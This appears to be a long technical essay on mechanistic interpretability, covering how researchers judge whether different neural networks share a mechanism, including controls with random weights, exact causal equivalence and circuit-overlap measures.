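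A third possibility is that the method of analysis reports M1 regardless of what the networks do. This does threaten the explanation of A, and no number of new seeds can rule it out. In the medium example, four independent matches multiply the odds by 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401. If a shared fault makes the method report a match in every case or in none, the four matches together multiply the odds by no more than 7, the factor for a single match. Paulo and Belrose suspected a similar problem when features matched between autoencoders that had all started from the same seed.

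So researchers who want to explain A should compare it with networks trained as similarly as possible, but analyse them in several ways. If they want to know how widely M1 occurs, they also need to vary the training.

### Patterns in untrained networks

Testing a method on networks that have not learned anything can show whether it reports patterns regardless of what a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

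Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in new examples were the words that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Both were well above the near-chance scores for a control that replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

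If untrained networks contain features that a language model can describe, some features will recur across seeds because of the text or the architecture, even though no network learned them, and this would make *f* high. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have a sparse structure that random networks mostly preserve, or that random networks may amplify it.

Features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike those of the trained models, did not become less specific in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for small models. This fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer. The autoencoder still found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

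Bricken and colleagues had another reason to think that their features reflected what the trained model had learned. When they removed the Arabic feature, the transformer became worse at predicting Arabic script. The autoencoder could not have been fitted to produce this effect, because it was trained only on a layer's activations, with no information about how they affect the output. A match that includes such effects is better evidence than a match between activations alone.

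Researchers can also correct for untrained patterns directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on *B* randomised copies of a network and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 randomised copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test, with 100 copies, to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer of the language model BERT, with large effects. But the difference between the trained model and the randomised copies was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, the results remained significant only in the middle layers.

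Researchers could apply the same test to recurrence by measuring how well a circuit in A matches its best counterpart in another trained network, and comparing this with its best matches in randomised copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which circuit searches and causal tests also produced explanations for random networks, so they need such a control just as sparse autoencoders and probes do.

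Passing this control shows that a match depends on something training produced, but not that it is specific to M1. An untrained network uses neither M1 nor M2, so the control measures how often matches occur when there is no mechanism to find, whereas *f* is how often they occur when the network uses M2. The rate *f* may well be much higher, because two mechanisms for the same task are likely to have more in common with each other than with random weights.

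### Different analysts, different circuits

The match rates also depend on many choices researchers make in the analysis. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or settings of a circuit search could produce very different circuits. Even a component's exact causal effect varied a lot between inputs.

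In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices matter for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. The choices included how to search for the circuit, how to ablate the connections outside it and how to measure its performance. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, about as little as the two circuits whose overlap Chen and colleagues had deliberately kept low.

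Part of this disagreement comes from differences in size. In about 18% of the pairs, one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 10,000, so they could have had at most 0.1% in common, even if the larger contained the smaller. But the circuits also supported different conclusions. Mahale turned each one into a statement about which layers were most important and how many components were involved, and two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common to a few in late layers.

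When Mahale held circuit size fixed and compared only the layers, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches did better than chance, though perhaps by less than one would hope. The study covers one model and one task, and the results might differ for others.

Mahale compared analyses of a single network, but the result suggests that comparing two networks with circuit searches has the same problem as comparing them with autoencoders. Two teams that choose different settings could fail to find a match even if network B were an exact copy of A. Using identical settings for both networks would avoid this, but a quirk of those settings could then more easily produce a false match.

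A better approach is to run the same range of settings on both networks and check whether analyses of A disagree with analyses of B more often than they disagree with each other. Mahale's results also suggest that researchers should compare circuits of similar size, because without that restriction the circuits from the searches disagreed more often than random ones did.

### When only one network matters

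Someone responsible for a deployed model may not care what most networks do, because they want to know how that model works and it might be unusual. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it describes individual cases rather than seeking general laws. He concedes that generalising would not matter if this were true, but thinks the search for universal circuits shows that the field does aim at general conclusions.

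That reply concerns the aims of the field, so it does not help the person with one model. But base rates can inform judgements about individual cases. A doctor interpreting a test result considers how common the disease is among similar patients, and relies on this less as the test gets more accurate. Similarly, recurrence can be evidence about a single network when direct tests of it are inconclusive.

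Similar networks can be hard to find. Trott points out that the available language models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built most of them for their own purposes. Retraining a very large model fifty times would also cost too much. Researchers studying such a model have to compare it with smaller or older ones, which makes it hard to defend the premise that A is typical of the group. The recurrence argument is therefore much easier to apply to small networks than to the models people most want to understand.

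Trott also considers that automated tools might make it easy to analyse every new model directly, so that nobody has to generalise from one to another. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other and differ. Automation would not settle the choice between M1 and M2 either, because finding one explanation of A quickly does not rule out the others.

### Four inferences from a match

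Researchers who find the same mechanism in several networks might draw any of four conclusions:

1. *Favouring an explanation of A.* The mechanism appears in other networks, so the explanation that attributes it to A is more likely to be right than its rival.
2. *Expecting the mechanism in an untested network.* The mechanism appears in the networks tested so far, so the next one will probably have it too.
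3. *Carrying over an intervention.* A change to the mechanism has a certain effect in A, so the corresponding change will have the same effect in B.
4. *Carrying over a finding of absence.* A thorough search found no sign of a mechanism in A, so B does not have it either.

Favouring an explanation of A requires a test that M1 passes more often than M2 does. Even if M1 and M2 pass a test equally often, past results can still be used to predict whether a new network will pass it. If 35 of 50 seeds pass, the next seed will pass with a probability of about 0.69, even if nobody knows whether M1 or M2 is responsible. The prediction is less reliable for a network with a different architecture or different data, because the 50 seeds give no direct evidence about the effect of those changes.

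To carry over an intervention, researchers have to know which parts of B correspond to the parts they changed in A, and those parts have to affect the output in the same way. The heads that suppress repeated names share a role in GPT-2 and Pythia but have opposite effects, so switching them off should help one model and hurt the other. Features can also respond to the same text without having the same measured effects. Among their closest matches, Bricken and colleagues report two features whose activations correlated at 0.98 but whose effects on next-token scores were negatively correlated. They think most of that disagreement was noise, because both features strongly promoted the one token that mattered, a full stop in citations of a scientific journal. Someone deciding whether to rely on the intervention would need to check whether such a disagreement is noise.

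How strongly a failed test counts against a mechanism depends on how often the test misses the mechanism when it is present. Under the strict standard in the table, a network that uses M1 fails the test 95% of the time, so a failure reduces the odds that it uses M1 by only about 5%. Under the loose standard, a failure divides those odds by five. A mechanism that is absent from one network may also be present in others. Duplicate-token heads, for example, were missing from one Pythia model but present in the larger ones. Even if the networks differ only in their seed and the test is perfect, finding a mechanism in none of 50 networks leaves a probability of 1/52, or about 2%, that the next one will have it. That may be low enough for describing typical networks but too high for ruling out a harmful mechanism.

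## Exact causal equivalence as the standard of sameness

How much evidence a match provides depends on the standard of sameness, and the strictest standard is exact causal equivalence. Under this standard, two mechanisms are the same only if every corresponding intervention has the same effect in both. Researchers can apply this test to neural networks, but not to brains or economies, because they can read and set every internal value of a network precisely.

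### Intervene then translate, or translate then intervene

The standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An alignment map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions in the same way. The algorithm is an exact description of the network if, for every intervention *I* that ω covers,

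τ(result of the network under *I*) = result of the algorithm under ω(*I*).

One can intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Exact causal equivalence requires that both always give the same result.

The algorithm can leave out a lot of detail and still be exact. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(*x* − *y*), ReLU(*y* − *x*) and ReLU(*x* + *y*), and the output is half their total. For 5 and 3, the neurons give 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. One can ignore the third neuron, merge the first two into one variable, and record only whether *x* is at least as large as *y*. This gives the algorithm "if *x* is at least as large, output *x*; otherwise output *y*".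 Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment that assigns separate groups of the network's parts to separate variables in the algorithm combines these three operations: ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values.

By this standard, two networks use the same mechanism if both align exactly with one algorithm. The algorithm must include intermediate steps, because an algorithm that only maps inputs to correct answers aligns with every network that solves the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to compare mechanisms without writing down the algorithm, but the method relies on a measure of similarity. Researchers test alignment with interchange interventions, and exact equivalence requires 100% interchange intervention accuracy in both networks.

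### Two ways to compute parity

The parity of three bits *a*, *b* and *c* is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose one network computes *a* xor *b* and then xors the result with *c*, while another computes *b* xor *c* and then xors the result with *a*. They give the same output for all eight inputs, so we can't tell them apart by comparing their outputs on ordinary runs.

Now we run both on the base input (1, 0, 1), but we replace the intermediate value with the one from the source input (0, 0, 1).

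| | (*a* xor *b*) xor *c* | *a* xor (*b* xor *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value on the base input | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate value on the source input | 0 | 1 |
| Output before the swap | 0 | 0 |
| Output after the swap | 1 | 0 |

The source differs from the base only in *a*. In the first network, this changes *a* xor *b*, so the swap changes the output from 0 to 1. In the second network, *b* xor *c* is the same for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing. The networks compute the same function by different mechanisms. The swap would refute a claim that the second network's intermediate value was *a* xor *b*.

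Not every swap would reveal the difference. With (0, 0, 0) as the source, the output changes from 0 to 1 in both networks. Of the 64 possible pairs of base and source, 32 give the same result in both, so a researcher who tried only a few pairs could easily miss the difference. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a network with perfect accuracy fails an interchange intervention and so does not implement the proposed algorithm under the alignment being tested.

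### Exact up to what?

In the parity example, it was obvious which value in one network corresponded to which value in the other, but this is rarely obvious in trained networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness guarantees agreement under corresponding interventions but doesn't determine where in the network each variable is represented. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences in location and encoding to disregard.

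Some of these decisions are easy. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, so the 3,628,800 possible orderings of a ten-neuron layer clearly should not count as different mechanisms. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving those coming out also leaves the network's output unchanged.

Rotating a network's activations can preserve its computation in some parts of the network but not in others. Layers read from a transformer's residual stream by taking weighted sums, so one can rotate the stream and adjust the weights to compensate, if the rotation is compatible with the network's normalisation step. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

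Geiger and colleagues show how overlooking a rotation can hide a simple mechanism. In their example, a model computes AND but stores its two inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The inputs (1, 1) become roughly (1.28, 0.60), and (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94). Replacing 1.28 with 0.34 in the first stored pair gives (0.34, 0.60), which doesn't encode any pair of inputs. If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first number and then rotate back, we replace exactly one input.

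### Do seeds differ only by a rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, claims that networks trained from different seeds differ almost only in this way. The first test uses a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that reads sequences of brackets, tracks how deeply they are nested and checks whether they are valid. The second uses nine seeds of Pythia-70m.

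McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on a network trained from one random seed and used it to reconstruct the activations of a network trained from another. He scored the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The scores were negative in most internal layers. He then found the single rotation that best aligned the two networks' activations on one batch of text, and repeated the reconstruction using that rotation. In the small transformer, the score came within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own network. In Pythia, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were large and statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

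However, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the same features in them. On the small transformer, McCann also tested random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations, and the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on it. Much of the recovery might therefore come from aligning the overall spread of the activations. When he checked whether individual features were active on the same text, the average correlation in Pythia rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is still far from a match.

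Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, about 99% of the autoencoder directions in Pythia's middle layers had a counterpart in other seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was over 0.9. If a random rotation separated the networks, the best match among several thousand directions would normally be below 0.2. The autoencoders may have shared starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose suspected in another case, or the rotations may be less random than they appear.

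Neither of these tests is causal. In his most relevant test of exact equivalence, McCann ablated ten components of the small transformer, one at a time, and checked whether the damage in one seed predicted the damage in another. He had already aligned the heads, neurons and residual streams as well as he could, and the seeds shared their input and output weights. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the threshold of 0.99 he had set in advance. Ten components are too few for precise correlations, but all four pairs of networks failed clearly, even though their outputs were almost identical. He also moved steering vectors, which push activations in a chosen direction, from one Pythia seed to others. Without a rotation, they did not have the intended effects. He recommends rotating them first, but did not test this in these experiments.

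The standard should therefore ignore rotations of the residual stream, since they don't change what a network computes. Whether two seeds differ only by a rotation has to be tested, and on McCann's own causal test, seeds of his small transformers seem to differ by more than that.

### Adding with different speeds

Relabelling the inputs is harder to judge. Some networks, like the clock networks discussed earlier, add numbers modulo 113 by turning them into angles. If the circle is divided into 113 equal steps, a network with speed 3 represents the number *a* by an angle of 3*a* steps, and one with speed 6 represents it by 6*a* steps.

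If we double every number before giving it to the speed-3 network, the two networks match exactly. For 10 + 15, the speed-3 network receives 20 and 30, so its angles are 60 and 90 steps, the same as the speed-6 network's angles for 10 and 15. It outputs 50, which is the doubled label for 25. Because 113 is prime, some multiplier always turns one speed into another.

Without relabelling, the networks don't match under the changes allowed so far. For the input 10, the angle is 30 steps in one network and 60 in the other. Rotating the plane adds the same number of steps to every angle, so it can't turn 3*a* into 6*a* for every *a*.

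Interchange interventions on whole angles would not reveal this difference. If we replace the angle for 10 with the angle for 20, the answer increases by 10 in both networks. But if we move the angle forward by six steps, the answer increases by 2 in the speed-3 network and by 1 in the other. So whether the two are exactly equivalent depends on whether the standard covers only swaps of internal states between real inputs or also other changes to those states.

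Trained networks are even harder to match, because they use several speeds at once and relabelling multiplies all of them by the same number. Chughtai and colleagues' four simple networks for this task each used a different number of speeds. Relabelling can't change that number, so no two of the four could match even if we allowed relabelling. Two networks with ten speeds each could match, but there are about 35.6 billion ways to choose ten speeds from the 56 available, and relabelling connects any one choice to at most 55 others. If each network's speeds were chosen at random, the probability of a match would be about 1 in 640 million.

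Exchanging the names *a* and *c* also turns (*a* xor *b*) xor *c* into (*c* xor *b*) xor *a*, which is the other parity network's algorithm. Anyone who treats the speed-3 and speed-6 networks as the same because of a relabelling should apparently treat the two parity networks as the same too, even though they gave different results under the same swap.

Whether to allow relabelling depends on the claim. Relabelling seems fine for a general claim about how networks add, such as that they turn numbers into angles, but it isn't for a prediction about what will happen to a particular input when someone changes a particular value, unless the researcher knows the relabelling and applies it. Language models also allow fewer relabellings. Doubling every number preserves addition, but exchanging "Paris" and "Rome" throughout a language would make many true sentences false.

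### With a flexible enough map, everything matches

The main objection to exact causal equivalence is that it is far too easy to satisfy when the alignment map is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. Their proof covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm can produce from real inputs, which are the kind researchers normally test.

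The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. No two inputs leave the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be laid out in an order that fits the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Suppose a layer of the second parity network computes *b* xor *c* but also retains faint traces of all three bits, so that each of the eight inputs produces a different state. A flexible map can identify the input from the state, calculate *a* xor *b*, and treat the answer as a value stored in the network. When someone swaps this value for another, the map converts the result back into a state that makes the network give the output the first algorithm requires. The second network then passes every test for computing *a* xor *b*, even though the map does the calculation.

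The theorem would not apply to an idealised version of the second network whose middle layer kept only *a* and *b* xor *c*, because the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) would produce the same state in that layer. Real layers seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct.

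They also tested whether training can find such maps. For the Mary-and-John task, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They then trained alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size while their weights were still random. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect alignment at every stage of training, even though the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps.

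A simpler task gave similar results. The network was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the pairs were of the same type, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. With linear maps, the proposed algorithms aligned well with the earlier layers but much less well with the third, which might suggest that the network had finished using the algorithms' variables by then. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map achieved over 80%.

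*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of an old problem in philosophy. Given enough freedom in matching physical states to steps in a computation, one can claim that almost any object runs almost any program. Philosophers had assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would solve the problem, and interchange interventions impose such requirements. The theorem suggests that these requirements solve the problem only if the matching is also limited.

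### Limiting the map

The natural response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues accept that the problem does not arise in the same way if the map must be linear. Their linear maps also gave more sensible results on Pythia, where alignment improved as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training.

There is a principled case for limiting the maps between two networks to the permutations, rescalings and rotations that their architecture permits. After such a change, the weights can be adjusted so that a network of the same design still computes the same function. An arbitrary non-linear map usually produces something that no network of that design could implement. These limits also prevent the map from performing the task itself.

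Limiting the map can cause researchers to miss mechanisms. Requiring a linear map assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is now considerable evidence that they store some information in other ways. If network A encodes *a* xor *b* along a line and network B encodes it along a curve, a test with linear maps may find the variable in A but not in B. The researcher would conclude that the mechanisms differ, when only the encoding does. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and think researchers have to decide case by case.

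Linear maps don't completely prevent false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase this risk. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

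Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs would help. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low, though similar maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Controls with random weights, like those described earlier, would also help.

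### When are two algorithms the same?

Cognitive scientists faced the same question about minds and computers decades earlier. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, in which they also use the same algorithm. A calculator and a schoolchild might be weakly equivalent at multiplication, but a psychologist who wants to explain how the child multiplies needs a model that is strongly equivalent to the child. Pylyshyn argued that establishing strong equivalence requires settling which operations are basic for each system, because one system may do in a single step what takes another several. He thought response times could provide evidence, since two systems with the same algorithm should take longer on the same problems.

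Strong equivalence assumes that there is a fact about when two algorithms are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition will capture what people mean by this. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's original subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, the modern version divides 21 by 6 to get a remainder of 3, finds that 3 divides 6 exactly, and stops. The original subtracts 6 from 21 repeatedly to get 15, 9 and 3, then subtracts 3 from 6 to get 3. Most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, but the original has intermediate values, such as 15, that never occur in the modern one.

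Causal abstraction can match the two versions if we treat each run of subtractions as one step and ignore the values in between. This doesn't work for a third version, which uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the remainder. On some inputs it shares no intermediate values with the modern version, yet people still call it the Euclidean algorithm.

Blass and colleagues also argue that the answer depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Suppose a program needs the output of one calculation as the input to another. It can store the whole output, which takes more memory, or recalculate each piece as needed, which takes more time. Someone writing for a small device may consider these two different algorithms, while someone with a large computer may consider the difference a minor detail of implementation.

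Their last argument is that small changes add up. Quicksort sorts a list by first choosing one item to divide the rest into larger and smaller ones. A common variant picks three items and uses the middle one. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to make it a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if the number grows to include the whole list, finding the middle item takes almost as much work as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. If each version is the same algorithm as the next, the first should be the same as the last, and it doesn't seem to be.

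Exact causal equivalence avoids this problem, because if A and B both match an algorithm perfectly under a fixed set of maps, there are no small differences to add up. However, it must draw a sharp line where ordinary usage doesn't. Computer scientists still propose precise definitions of an algorithm. For example, *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, or records of the steps a program takes. Blass and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that any such definition suits every purpose, but they accept that one can suit a particular purpose. A researcher who uses exact causal equivalence should therefore specify the algorithm, interventions and maps it covers, and explain why they fit the inference being made.

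### What an exact match would allow

Exact equivalence is most useful for carrying an intervention over from one network to another. If networks A and B both align with one algorithm, a researcher can translate a change in A into a change in the algorithm, and then into a change in B. The theory guarantees the same effect, at least for the interventions it covers. For example, a researcher who wants to push an angle forward by six steps would first need to know that the theory covers pushes as well as swaps. The guarantee also extends only to the variables in the algorithm. In the network that finds the larger of two numbers, the algorithm leaves out the third neuron, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing that neuron alone.

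An exact match can be strong evidence for one explanation of A over another, because a network that uses a different mechanism should rarely pass the test. This holds only if the map is limited. With an unlimited map, M1 and M2 both align with every network that meets the theorem's conditions, so a match favours neither. Even with a limited map, more than one explanation can pass a strict test, as happened with XOR.

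An exact match between A and B gives some reason to expect the mechanism in an untested network, but no more than a match between any other two networks would. Exact matches are likely to be rare under such a strict standard. The addition networks, for example, have different sets of speeds, which would rule out a match in nearly every case.

A finding that network A lacks a mechanism applies to network B only if the equivalence covers the whole of both networks. Suppose two language models, A and B, have exactly equivalent circuits for the Mary-and-John task, and a thorough search of A finds no mechanism for recognising when someone is testing the model. B could still have such a mechanism entirely outside the matching circuit.

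All of these inferences require an exact match, which trained networks will almost never have. Interchange intervention accuracy includes the case in which base and source are the same input, so a mistake on the task counts as a failed intervention. A network that gets one answer in a thousand wrong therefore can't be exactly equivalent to an algorithm that is always right, or to another network that makes different mistakes.

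More testing makes a match even less likely. Suppose a network follows an algorithm on 99.9% of swaps. If its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 swaps without a failure, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000. A researcher who runs more tests is therefore more likely to reject the right explanation.

A failure also barely changes the odds, as with the strict standard in the earlier table, because it has too many possible causes. The networks may use different mechanisms, the map may be too simple for the encoding, or one network may have made a single mistake. The two parity networks disagree on half of all swaps, while two near-perfect copies of one mechanism might disagree on one in a thousand, but both pairs fail the test of exact causal equivalence.

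## Approximate overlap as the standard of sameness

Most researchers who compare trained networks use a looser standard, approximate overlap, which counts two mechanisms as the same if a measured similarity exceeds a threshold. Under this standard, the two near-perfect copies can count as the same and the two parity networks as different. But some researchers measure similarity by counting the parts that two circuits share, others by testing how well one network's activations predict another's, and others by checking how closely the effects of interventions on the two networks match. A pair of mechanisms can score high on one measure and low on another.

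### Structure, representation and effect

The usual measure of structural overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of parts that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. Computing the index requires common labels for the parts. Circuits within one network have them, because the connection from one head to another is the same connection in every circuit. Networks trained from different seeds have no common labels, so researchers have to match their parts first, as they did for the head-stability scores. Most studies of structural overlap therefore compare circuits for different tasks or inputs inside one network. If shared parts don't reliably indicate shared mechanisms even within one network, they are unlikely to be more reliable between networks.

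Researchers measure representational overlap by predicting each activation in one network from a weighted sum of the other's activations and checking how large the error is. They need to do this in both directions, because the activations of a network that stores both *x* and *y* can perfectly predict those of one that stores only *x*, but not the other way round.

Causal overlap relaxes the requirement that intervening and then translating gives exactly the same result as translating and then intervening. It measures how far apart the two results are. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) takes the largest distance over all interventions and leaves open how to measure the distance between two states. Geiger and colleagues assign a probability to each intervention so that one can take an average instead. Interchange intervention accuracy is such an average.

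The worst-case and average distances can lead to very different conclusions. If the output is 0 or 1, a single disagreement makes the largest distance 1, so the worst case is the same for the two parity networks as for two copies that disagree once in a thousand swaps. Their average distances are 0.5 and 0.001, respectively.

But an average depends on which interventions go into it. The two parity networks disagree after a swap only when the source input differs from the base in exactly one of *a* and *c*. If the source always differs from the base in one bit chosen at random, they disagree two thirds of the time instead of half. If the source reverses all three bits, they never disagree, so a researcher would conclude they use the same algorithm.

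### How much overlap chance produces

Two circuits will share some connections by chance. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and each circuit contains 100 of them. If the circuits were random, each connection in the first would have a 10% chance of being in the second, so they would share 10 on average. Random circuits with *a* and *b* connections out of *N* share *ab*/*N* on average. Most random pairs of 100 would share between 5 and 15, so an overlap of 12 would be unremarkable, while an overlap of 40 would be strong evidence of something other than chance.

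| Connections in each circuit (out of 1,000) | Shared by chance | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 90 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.33 |

A Jaccard index of 0.3 is therefore well above chance for small circuits but slightly below chance for circuits that cover half the network. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares overlap with chance for circuits that each contain 5% of a model's parameters. Circuits for different datasets shared 13% to 18% of their parameters, compared with about 5% for a randomly selected circuit.

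The overlap expected by chance also depends on how strictly heads are selected. *K-MSHC* (2025) reports about 20% overlap between grammar and arithmetic circuits in a Gemma model when the circuits include weaker heads, and very little when they include only the strongest. It concludes that the model has dedicated "super-heads" for each kind of task. This may be right, but stricter selection also leaves smaller sets of heads, which overlap less by chance.

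Choosing parts uniformly at random can be too weak a control. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the layers of attention heads) are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, 40 of them MLP blocks, and every circuit contains all 40 blocks plus 60 heads picked at random. Two such circuits would share about 44 components, for a Jaccard index of 0.28. This is five times the chance value in the table, although nothing about either circuit is specific to its task. A fairer control would draw random circuits with the same mix of MLP blocks and heads.

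### Different tasks, same parts

The figures for Llama come from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by Li and Subramani (2026), who extracted circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every head and MLP block contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% of these components. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples.

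With one estimation method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. But two methods applied to the same task in the same model produced circuits with an average index of only 0.23. Anyone using a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that many unrelated tasks share a mechanism, and that a single task in a single model usually has two mechanisms. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix the second mistake but make the first one worse.

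The overlap between tasks also showed up when circuits were ablated. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, or 5.4 points with the other method. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that these are general-purpose parts that the model needs for almost anything. If so, two circuits can share most of their parts even when their tasks have little in common.

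With smaller units, the problem is too little overlap. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons, circuits for different tasks had almost nothing in common, except for two sets of science questions from the same source. Ablating a task's own neurons now did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. However, circuits for different examples of the same task also had little in common. The neurons shared by most examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in one Gemma model behaved much like the neuron circuits.

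Even for one pair of tasks, the amount of overlap can depend on the model. The Mary-and-John task and a task about the colours of objects share 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, according to earlier work that Li and Subramani cite. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the ten most important heads for each task in two larger models, and finds that the tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. It doesn't try to quantify exactly how similar two circuits are, which it calls very complex.

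### Same computation, different parts

Structural overlap can also be low when the computation is the same, as Makou and colleagues concluded from their 75 circuits for copying common and rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for words of different frequencies had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for repeated searches with fresh words of the same frequency. Most of the difference between the circuits therefore came from repeating the search, which a researcher who ran only one search per frequency would have missed.

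The differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by every condition and added those that appeared only for one word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that frequency and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much. In the smallest model, where structural overlap was highest, the gain on the other frequencies was 81% as large. Overlap was lowest in the model where the circuits were most interchangeable, although the smallest model is a poor comparison because it often failed the task.

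The control, the small transformers trained to follow two rules, shows how much circuits overlap when the mechanisms really differ. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was a copy from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

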